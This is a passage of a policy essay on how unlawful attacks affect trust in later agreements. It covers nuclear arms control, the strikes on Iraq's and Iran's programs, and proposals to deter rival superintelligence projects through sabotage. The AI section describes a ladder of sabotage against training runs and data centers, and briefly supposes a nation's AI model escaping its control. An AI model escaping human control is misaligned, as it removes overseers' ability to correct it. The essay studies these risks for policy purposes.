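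American officials gave China, not Ukraine, as the main reason. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying that true arms control was impossible without China because of its rapidly growing arsenal. Donald Trump called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty". Opponents of the old limits argued that they left the United States with too few weapons to deter Russia and China at once, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. This change in American interests would have weakened the case for New START even if Russia had never attacked Ukraine.

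Little has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

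On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine or the American conflict with Iran. Xi restated China's existing positions on disarmament but, as the Arms Control Association noted, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Two of the three governments were fighting wars that many others considered unlawful, but all three still promised to talk. It is unclear whether they can agree on anything binding, and the main obstacle so far has been the size of China's arsenal relative to the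 other two.

### Why each agreement was late

The next table sorts the delays by the reasons that officials gave and by what they did.

| Use of force | What it held up | Length of the delay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Opening of SALT | About 13 months | Punishment, then a change of president |
| Haiphong, 1972 | SALT I | None | None |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | SALT II | Senate never voted | Domestic politics and punishment |
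| Iraq, 1998, and Yugoslavia, 1999 | START II | 16 months, after a wait of more than three years | Domestic politics and punishment |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Trade deal | 4 months | Punishment and domestic politics |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Arms control talks | 14 months | Punishment |
| Crimea, 2014 | New START | None | None |
| Ukraine, 2022 | A successor to New START | No negotiations by December 2026 | Punishment and pressure, then changed interests |

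"Punishment" here includes anger and a wish not to seem to condone the attack. The documents seldom separate these motives, and officials may have had all of them.

SALT II and START II, the two treaties that stalled longest, both needed a vote in a legislature where they already had powerful opponents. An attack gave those opponents a respectable argument and made the treaty's supporters reluctant to work for it. Legislators who had always distrusted Moscow or Washington could say so to a more receptive audience. The attacks may therefore have reduced cooperation without changing many minds about whether the other side would comply.

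Leaders' public reasons are an imperfect guide to their motives. Carter had reason to keep quiet about any doubts that the Soviets would comply, because voicing them would have made the treaty harder to revive. The American records from 1968 are better evidence because they include officials' private advice. Comparable Soviet, Russian and Chinese records are much scarcer, so judgments about those governments' motives are less certain.

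### How verification replaced trust

Distrust may also be hard to find because these treaties hardly relied on trust. Under SALT I, neither side sent inspectors to the other's territory. Each used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The negotiators chose limits they could check by satellite.

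Suppose, with invented figures, that a government gains 10 from a treaty if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival secretly cheats. The government should sign only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 67%, where the expected gain and loss are equal. In an earlier example, an unlawful attack lowered the chance that the attacker would honor an arms control treaty from 75% to 62%, which would be enough to prevent this treaty.

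Now suppose that satellites detect cheating nine times out of ten, and early enough for the government to respond, so that detected cheating costs it only 5. The average loss from cheating falls to

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 20) = 6.5

and the government should sign if the chance of compliance is above 6.5 ÷ 16.5, or about 39%. It can now sign with an attacker it trusts much less. A rival that expects to be caught also has less reason to cheat, which makes compliance likelier whatever the rival's character.

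Verification helps explain how the Soviet Union could sign SALT I while the United States was bombing its ally, and how Reagan could observe SALT II while accusing Moscow of breaking it. It also limits what the nuclear cases can show about other agreements. If governments designed a treaty to work between enemies, its survival after an attack does not show that the attacker was still credible. An agreement without verification might have collapsed after the same attack.

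Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. New START limited warheads, so it allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data and notices whenever weapons moved. Inspectors need visas, flights and the host's permission, all of which a war can take away. In 2022 Russia complained that sanctions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. Washington denied this. The use of force could disrupt the checks that let each side rely less on the other's reputation, even if it damaged neither side's reputation.

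After inspections stopped, the State Department still judged that Russia had probably not gone far above the warhead limit, but it could no longer confirm the number. This uncertainty is tolerable between countries with thousands of warheads, since a small excess would not change either side's ability to destroy the other. It would be much more serious under a treaty that allowed each side only a few warheads. When New START expired, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the two presidents could still choose to restore inspections and data exchanges. They had not done so by December 2026.

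Verification also covers only promises that leave physical traces. It can reveal a missile silo under construction, but it gives no comparable warning that a government intends to break a promise not to attack.

### The agreements that leave no record

All these governments had unusually strong reasons to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and each was paying for weapons that it might not need if the other stopped building. China had negotiated for 13 years to join the World Trade Organization. If a nuclear treaty is worth 50 to a government, in arbitrary units, and distrust after an attack reduces this by 5, the government will still sign. The same distrust would rule out a modest agreement, on shared research for example, that is worth only 3.

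After an unlawful attack, governments may give up on modest agreements without ever proposing them, leaving no record in the archives. Historians who study famous treaties will see the large agreements that survived and miss these smaller ones. The cases above have the same bias, because each began with a negotiation or treaty important enough to be already under way. They show that an unlawful attack need not prevent a valuable agreement between rivals, but not how many less valuable agreements such attacks prevent, or what happens to an attacker that its partners can ignore without much loss.

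A better test would list the agreements that two governments were considering before an attack and follow all of them, including the minor ones. Part of such a list exists for December 1998. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, planned to go to Moscow in January to begin negotiating START III, which would have cut each side to about 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. After the strikes on Iraq and the Duma's postponement of START II, the United States dropped the plan to start negotiations on that visit. The two governments later discussed general principles but never concluded the treaty. The plan depended on START II, which had many other problems, so nobody can say how much the air strikes contributed.

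Delay can also change what an agreement can achieve. The United States first tested missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads in August 1968, the month of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and began deploying them in 1970. By the time the two sides signed SALT I, a ban would have meant giving up weapons already in service, and the agreement limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Even if the talks had opened on September 30, 1968, they might not have stopped these weapons, since the Pentagon wanted them. But the invasion helped delay the talks by a year, during which a ban would have been easier.

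## Negotiations after strikes on nuclear programs in Iraq and Iran

In most of the nuclear cases above, the government deciding whether to sign was not the one under attack. Agreement should be harder to reach when a state bombs a rival's weapons program and then asks the rival to accept limits on it. Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the closest precedents for a strike on an AI program.

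### Osirak and the return of Sinai

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs and that the raid was self-defense. Twelve days later, in Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and found Iraq entitled to redress. Governments have rarely agreed so completely that a use of force was illegal. Even the United States voted for the resolution, after making sure it contained no sanctions.

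At the time of the raid, Israel still had to return a large part of the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. Their 1979 peace treaty required Israel to return all of the peninsula, which it had captured in 1967, by April 1982. It had handed back about two-thirds by early 1980. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, also had a personal reason to feel deceived. He had met Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, three days before the raid, and Begin had not mentioned it.

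Egypt condemned the attack but kept to the treaty. On August 3, less than two months after the raid, it signed a protocol with Israel creating the Multinational Force and Observers to monitor the Sinai after Israel left. Sadat and Begin met again in Alexandria later that month. Israel completed its withdrawal on schedule on April 25, 1982, after its soldiers forcibly removed protesting settlers from the town of Yamit. The two countries still disagreed about a small strip at Taba, which arbitrators awarded to Egypt in 1988.

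Israel kept its peace treaty with Egypt after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, so it would have been wrong to infer from the strike that Israel would break the treaty. Downs and Jones's theory predicts this, because Israel valued peace with Egypt, its most powerful neighbor, far more than any relationship with Iraq, which had been formally at war with it since 1948.

Egypt's beliefs are less clear. If it had canceled the treaty, Israel would have kept the last third of Sinai, so Egypt had good reason to keep the treaty even if it trusted Begin less. Both governments also received large amounts of American aid, which a collapse of the treaty would have put at risk.

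Other governments punished Israel for a while. The United States delayed deliveries of F-16 fighters until August. In September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, voted to stop giving Israel technical assistance. Neither measure protected anyone against Israel cheating on an agreement. In November, the United States signed a memorandum on strategic cooperation with Israel, but suspended it within three weeks because Israel had extended its law to the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria.

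Iraq had no agreements with Israel to cancel, so the raid's effect has to be judged from Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. Meanwhile, it built up a much larger secret uranium enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the raid turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that a working reactor might have given Saddam Hussein a bomb sooner. Either way, a program in hidden buildings is harder to limit by treaty than one large, visible reactor.

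### Iran before the strikes

Iran already doubted American promises before the strikes. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, arguing that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later.

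Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it again, but American officials said they could not bind a successor. Biden kept most of the sanctions. In February 2025, with Trump back in office, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, argued against new talks because Trump had torn up the last agreement.

Khamenei then changed his mind, reportedly after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. On April 12, 2025, Iranian and American delegations sat in separate rooms in Muscat while Omani officials carried messages between them. The two sides had held five rounds of talks by the end of May.

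### Two attacks during negotiations

A sixth round of talks was due in Muscat on June 15, according to Public Radio of Armenia's *US must rule out more strikes before new talks*, a reprinted BBC report. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On June 19 the White House said that Trump saw a substantial chance of negotiations and would decide within two weeks whether to join the war. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

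The United States called the strikes self-defense, and many governments rejected this. But the timing of the strikes damaged American credibility whether or not they were legal. Even an Iranian official who thought the bombing lawful would have learned that ongoing talks, and a public hint of a two-week delay, gave no protection from attack.

Soon after the US strikes, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, told the BBC that talks could not resume until Washington ruled out further strikes, and asked whether Iran would face another "act of aggression" during negotiations, as reported in Dawn's *US must rule out more strikes before talks can resume* (2025). He also asked what the Americans would offer to create the "necessary confidence", according to The Jerusalem Post.

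A month later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, demanded in a Financial Times interview, also carried by The Irish Times (2025), that the United States explain why it had attacked during negotiations, ensure it would not do so again during future talks, and pay for the damage. In another article, he called the attack a "profound betrayal of diplomacy" and said the two countries had been close to a breakthrough, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Reach a New Nuclear Agreement, Washington Must Win Tehran's Trust*.

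Iran resumed negotiations on February 6, 2026, apparently without any such assurance. It had just put down the largest protests in years by killing thousands of people, and the United States was assembling its largest force in the region since 2003. On February 28, during the talks, the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Khamenei on the first day and later killed Ali Larijani, a senior security official who had taken part in the negotiations.

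This time the American government's reasons for the war included changing Iran's regime as well as stopping its nuclear program. A government that might give up its uranium to avoid an attack has much less reason to do so if it thinks the attacker wants to overthrow it anyway.

### The loss of inspections

The day after the June 2025 ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's remaining inspectors left in early July. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume cooperation. Iran abandoned that arrangement in the autumn, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. It still let inspectors visit undamaged facilities, but not the bombed ones. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said inspectors would have to wait until the agency had rules for visiting sites that had come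 under military attack.

The strikes damaged an agreement between Iran and the IAEA, which had taken no part in them. Iran was angry with the agency, whose board had criticized Iran the day before the war began, but anger alone does not explain why Iran admitted inspectors to some sites and not others. Inspectors at a bombed site would report what had survived, which could help the attackers choose their next targets. Washington also wanted this information more than any other, so Iran could hope to get something in return for it. Iran's actions are therefore consistent with both fear of further strikes and an attempt to bargain.

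The attack on Iran weakened the verification that a new agreement would need. The Security Council had warned of this in 1981, when it called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. Verification helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreements despite having little trust in each other, and a strike on a weapons program can reduce both trust and verification.

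### What the June 2026 memorandum guaranteed

A ceasefire began on April 8, 2026. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. But on June 17 the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-point memorandum brokered by Pakistan. Iran signed under a blockade, which might raise the question of whether its consent was coerced under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

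In the American text, summarized in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026), both countries agreed to end military operations permanently and not to use or threaten force against each other again. In the Iranian version, they also promise not to start any war or military operation, according to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026). Both governments had made nearly the same promise decades earlier when they joined the UN. If Iran doubted the UN promise, it had little reason to believe this one unless something else supported it.

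The memorandum offered some support by dividing the exchange into steps:

- The United States would start lifting its blockade immediately and finish within 30 days. It would also issue waivers at once so that Iran could export oil.
- Iran would arrange free passage for commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days and clear mines.
- While the two sides negotiated a final deal, Iran would leave its nuclear program as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.
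- American forces would leave the areas near Iran within 30 days after a final deal.

A senior American official compared the arrangement to a dial, with Iran getting more economic relief as its behavior improves. A gradual exchange like this suits two governments that expect each other to cheat.

However, the United States could take back its main concession more easily than Iran could. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while American officials said the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). A president can withdraw a waiver in a day, but Iran would need far longer to enrich diluted uranium again, and would have to do so in plants that the United States had already shown it could bomb. The memorandum did envisage ending all sanctions, but the final deal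 was to set the schedule.

The text also provided for a body to monitor compliance. Iran had reason to expect little from the planned Security Council resolution endorsing the final deal. The Council had endorsed the 2015 deal too, in Resolution 2231, and the United States left that deal three years later. If the United States broke the new deal, it could veto any Council response.

Before negotiators met, Spetalnick (2026) reported in *Explainer-What challenges could stand in the way of a final US-Iran deal?* that most analysts doubted the United States and Iran could reach a final settlement in the 60 days the memorandum allowed. Within two weeks of the signing, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator said that talks with mediators in Doha had focused on American violations of the memorandum, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Doha talks focused on US violations of MoU, frozen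 asstes*, 2026).

The ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States accused Iran of violating the memorandum, which Iran denied, and the 60 days ran out in August. Iran had put its own credibility in doubt, so American conduct cannot be the only reason for the failure. Even then, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, described the memorandum as the future "centre of gravity" of Iran's foreign policy, according to Press TV's *President Pezeshkian* (2026). His government wanted the agreement even though it said it could not trust the United States.

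### What Iran now says it needs

In September, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Qatar had given Washington seven Iranian conditions for talks. He did not publish the list. Separately, he said that before the war could end, Iran wanted a halt to the fighting everywhere, access to its frozen funds and the lifting of the blockade (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran sends US 7 conditions for talks, awaits Trump response*).

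Days later, mediators carried messages between the United States and Iran in the first such talks for months. Araghchi demanded a halt to American attacks, and hardline Iranian media objected to the contacts, according to Geo News' *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026). By September 30, the talks had turned to guarantees and which country should act first, according to an Al Arabiya report cited by the Russian state outlet Vesti. Al Arabiya's source said that Iran's plan for a seven-day sequence of steps needed substantial changes. Trump rejected the plan.

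A dispute over which side acts first is better evidence of distrust than a speech, because the order matters only if each side fears that the other will take what it is given and then stop. In October, Araghchi said that several rounds of negotiations with the Americans had all led to attempts to start a war against Iran, according to Sputnik's *'We have no trust in the Americans'* (2026). He may well have meant it, but a negotiator can also use a claim of distrust to ask for more.

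Trump told CNN on November 8 that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress, according to Salem (2026) in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. This was a weak assurance, because a president can abandon a remark made in an interview with almost no consequences, and because it left Trump to judge what counted as progress.

On December 5, Araghchi told a conference in Doha that the June memorandum was an "available basis" for talks and that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview published the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States, but that Washington could earn its trust either by meeting the seven demands or by first taking confidence-building measures that would let the two sides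 discuss the demands in detail (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). As of early December, the two governments had not agreed on either option.

A calculation shows why Iran asks for money and guarantees together. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that Iran would lose 20 by giving up its enriched uranium and 100 if it were attacked again. Suppose also that it sees a 50% chance of attack if it keeps the uranium, which is an expected loss of 50. Because giving up the uranium would already lose it 20, Iran should agree only if the chance of an attack afterwards is below 30%.

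Two attacks during negotiations may have convinced Iran that the chance of attack would still be 40% after it gave up the uranium. It should then refuse, even though it fully believes the American threat. But if it also received money and sanctions relief worth 15, its net loss from giving up the uranium would be only 5, and it should agree at any risk below 45%. Payment can thus partly make up for a lack of trust, if Iran receives it before giving up the uranium. The United States has the opposite worry, that Iran will take the money and keep the uranium.

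### Separating the strikes from the 2018 exit

The 2018 exit had already shown Iran that an American president could abandon a deal that Iran was keeping. Iran's behavior after that exit and after the bombing suggests that it distrusted Washington more in 2026 because it had been bombed.

| | After the 2018 exit | After the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with the United States | Indirect talks in 2021–22 and again from April 2025 | None until February 2026 |
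| Guarantee that Iran asked for | That a later president would not leave the deal | That the United States would not attack during talks |
| Inspections | Iran ended extra inspections in 2021 but kept the basic ones | Parliament suspended cooperation, and bombed sites stayed closed |

The change in Iran's demands is the clearest sign that the strikes had a separate effect from the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. After the withdrawal, Iran worried that American concessions would not last. After the strikes in June 2025, it also worried that negotiating would not keep it safe, which the withdrawal could hardly have caused. Iran still negotiated with the same president seven years after the withdrawal, but the strikes interrupted those talks for almost eight months.

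The effects of the American exit from the 2015 deal and of the strikes are still hard to separate. Iran enriched uranium close to weapons grade only after the United States had left the deal, and that uranium became a main argument for attacking. The exit therefore helped to cause the strikes. It probably also made them more damaging to American credibility, because Iran could see both as the acts of a country that does not feel bound by its agreements. If the United States had kept the deal and then bombed Iran over something else, Iranian officials might have been readier to treat the attack as an exception.

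After June 2025, European governments also brought back UN sanctions, and mass protests shook the Iranian government. Both affected what Iran wanted from a deal and how badly it needed one, so the gap in the talks does not reflect lost trust alone.

### Governments that condemned the strikes and signed anyway

Iran's distrust does not show that other states became more wary of American promises. Schmidt found that when a state left a treaty, only the other members pulled back from it. Likewise, several third states that had objected to the strikes on Iran in June 2025 made agreements with the United States within five months.

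| Government | Position in mid-2025 | Later agreement with the United States | Another reason to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Condemned the American strikes | Trade deal, July 2025 | Tariff of 19% instead of a threatened 29% |
| Indonesia | Joined a BRICS statement calling the strikes on Iran a breach of the UN Charter | Framework for a trade agreement, July 2025 | Tariff of 19% instead of a threatened 32% |
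| China | Condemned the American strikes | One-year trade truce, autumn 2025 | Threat of a further 100% tariff |
| Saudi Arabia | Condemned Israel's strikes and voiced concern about the American ones | Defense agreement, November 2025 | Dependence on American arms and protection |

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. Its July 2025 statement did not name the attackers.

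None of these governments appears to have cited the strikes as a reason to refuse an agreement or to ask for better guarantees. This is evidence against the view that a state has a single reputation, which an unlawful attack damages so badly that partners turn away on every subject. It is weak evidence that their trust was intact, because the reasons in the last column would have led most of them to sign anyway. Indonesia, for example, could prefer a 19% tariff to a 32% one without much faith in American promises, because it could withdraw its own concessions if Washington raised the tariff again.

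American tariff policy also gave trading partners a much more obvious reason to doubt American trade promises than anything that happened in Iran. A partner that asked in 2025 for protection against sudden tariff increases was probably thinking of the increases it had just seen. Even if the strikes added to its doubts, nobody could tell from the terms of the deal.

The pressure weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of these tariffs did not authorize them. Researchers might have been able to see what partners would do with less at stake if the war with Iran had not begun eight days later. Any government that became slower to sign after that could have been reacting to the ruling, the war or the rise in fuel prices that the war caused.

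A missing agreement can also mislead. Brazil condemned the June 2025 strikes as a violation of international law and did not get a general trade deal that year. Instead, the United States imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, which Trump linked to Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A researcher who counted only condemnations and treaties would have recorded Brazil as pulling back because of the strikes.

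After the 2026 attack, some of its critics kept working with Washington on security. Russia and China condemned the war, but in November both joined the United States at Shenzhen in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Pakistan brokered the June memorandum, and in December it again offered to host talks, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026). A mediator may doubt that either side will keep its word, but it would probably not make the effort if it thought an agreement was worthless.

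Spain did cite the law in March 2026, when it refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for attacks on Iran. Its ministers said that such operations fell outside the UN Charter. Spain was refusing to take part in the war, which did not show that it expected the United States to break its agreements. Trump responded by threatening to cut off trade with Spain. That gave other governments a reason not to mention the strikes when they turned down an American proposal, whatever their real motive.

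## Negotiating AI limits after a strike on a rival's AI program

Some strategists expect governments to attack a rival's advanced AI program before it succeeds, as Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear programs of Iraq and Iran. The best-known version of this idea comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They hope that the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections and eventually develop AI together. But a government that carries out the threat also gives its rival a reason to doubt its later promises.

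### Deterring a dash for AI dominance

The proposal is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that no rival could resist. If that state lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Hendrycks and two colleagues conclude that rivals will disable the project before either happens, and that no government will dare to race far ahead because every government can foresee this. The researchers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear superpowers from attacking each other.

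They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- Spies read the messages of a rival's developers and break into their devices.
- Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or make the chips fail more often.
- Visible cyberattacks delete code or disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles or bombs hit data centers or the power plants that serve them.
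- The attacker strikes many data centers at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary because sabotage is easier. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as a use of force, so it is debatable whether the steps short of bombing break the UN Charter. Bombing a data center is clearly a use of force. It would be hard to excuse if the rival's laboratory were still years from giving that state overwhelming power, because preventive attacks are usually illegal. Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND makes this point about preventive attacks in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

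Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state that tries to dominate everyone through superintelligence is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect that to change. If governments come to agree with them, an attacker's claim of self-defense will be more convincing and its reputation for compliance will suffer less. Until then, many governments would probably see a bombing as a breach of the Charter.

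### What the authors and their critics expect afterwards

Hendrycks and colleagues do not believe states would keep to a voluntary pause in AI development. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They think a state able to sabotage its rival can demand inspections. The rival, in their view, has reason to accept, because inspectors can show that a data center is only running ordinary consumer services. They do not expect the standoff to last decades. As AI makes countries richer, relations might improve enough for governments to develop a superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement on how to divide the benefits.

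Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would give them one. Pressure might also bring reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides.

These arguments rely mostly on the threat of attack. Neither the original chapter on deterrence nor the later reply addresses whether a state that has carried out an attack could still make promises its victim would believe. The closest the proposal comes is a remark that some cyberattacks leave few signs and would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". That may be true of an attack that nobody notices, but it doesn't apply to a bombing.

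Even if rival governments have little trust to lose, they may have just enough for a modest agreement, and a strike could remove it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that trust is low when they say that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Critics have focused on whether the threat would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment written soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither could be sure when its rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. They wrote that each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated these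 objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that the red lines are unclear and that outsiders could not monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe reliably.

These objections also matter for trust, because a government can obey a red line only if it knows where the line is. If a rival bombs a state that believes it has complied, that state learns that restraint offers no protection and has less reason to accept a treaty that requires more restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with some ambiguity, and that governments can clarify the lines through continual talks. They also say that an early, limited attack can show a rival that it has gone too far.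 This works only if the rival understands what it did wrong and believes that stopping will end the attacks.

If a government had clearly warned for years that it would disable a certain kind of project, doing so might damage its reputation less, because nobody would be surprised. But other governments would already have lowered their trust when they heard the warning, because they would have learned from it that the government would attack despite the Charter.

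Mueller's chapter comes closest to addressing later agreements. He observes that reputations change slowly, that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and that they believe actions over words when the two conflict. If the victim can trace a preventive attack, it may conclude that the attacker is preparing for war. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programs, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A strike would break that promise, and the attacker would have to make it again to get a deal.

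### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

In September 2026, China and the United States held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They wanted a way to tell each other about shared concerns (Euronews, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*, 2026). They agreed to set up a communication channel and planned another round of talks for November on the technology's risks and benefits (Reuters, quoted in Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).

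Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

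Other governments have proposed broader agreements. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

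On November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham urged countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, as his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to reach a deal that year. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

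None of the published plans would limit how powerful an AI system a country may build. Members would commit to less than under a treaty with such limits, so a government could join without trusting the others much. If a partner secretly ignores a statement of principle, the honest members lose little.

However, a government that warns others it has lost control of an AI might be giving them a reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues list a rival's loss of control over its AI among the dangers that would justify sabotage. If one country had already bombed another's AI program, the victim would probably hesitate to tell the attacker that a model had escaped, so the most important warnings might go unsent even if the alert channel stayed open.

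### Which agreements a strike would put in doubt

Downs and Jones's first condition, that similar pressures affect both commitments, clearly holds for an AI strike and a treaty limiting AI. A government would bomb a rival's data centers because it feared falling behind, and the same fear could lead it to train a forbidden model in secret. The strike and the treaty also both concern AI, so the target would hardly see them as unrelated.

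Their second condition, that the violator values the later agreement no more than the broken one, is harder to judge. The attacker may value an AI treaty more than it valued its Charter promise to the target, because the treaty would restrain the rival it fears. The target could therefore expect the attacker to keep the treaty. But the treaty serves the attacker only as long as the attacker believes the target is complying. If it begins to suspect cheating, it will fear the target again and have a reason both to cheat and to launch another strike.

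A third state with no advanced AI of its own is an unlikely target, and the attacker's fear of falling behind in AI has little to do with how it would treat that state's farm exports. A state that makes the rival's chips or hosts its data centers has more reason to worry. Mueller's chapter lists chip factories, power supplies and even individual researchers among possible targets.

The table applies this reasoning to several agreements. Its last column contains predictions from the theory, because nobody has measured how an AI strike affects trust.

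| Later agreement | Could fear of falling behind lead the attacker to break it? | Expected loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI training, with the target | Yes | Large |
| A promise not to strike again, with the target | Yes | Large |
| Limits on AI training, with a third state that has advanced AI | Yes | Moderate to large |
| Supply of AI chips, with a third state | Yes, by diverting or blocking supplies | Moderate |
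| Reporting of AI incidents, with the G20 | Sometimes, if a report would reveal progress | Small to moderate |
| Tariffs on farm goods, with a third state | Hardly | Small |

The United States and China, however, have put their AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, so officials who walked out after an AI strike would also be leaving the tariff talks. Most of that damage would come from anger or from tying the two issues together, and it would be little evidence of whether either country still expected the other to honor a tariff cut.

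### How much trust a bargain needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 from an AI treaty if its partner complies and loses 15 if the partner cheats. If *p* is the chance that the partner complies, the government should sign when

10*p* > 15(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60.

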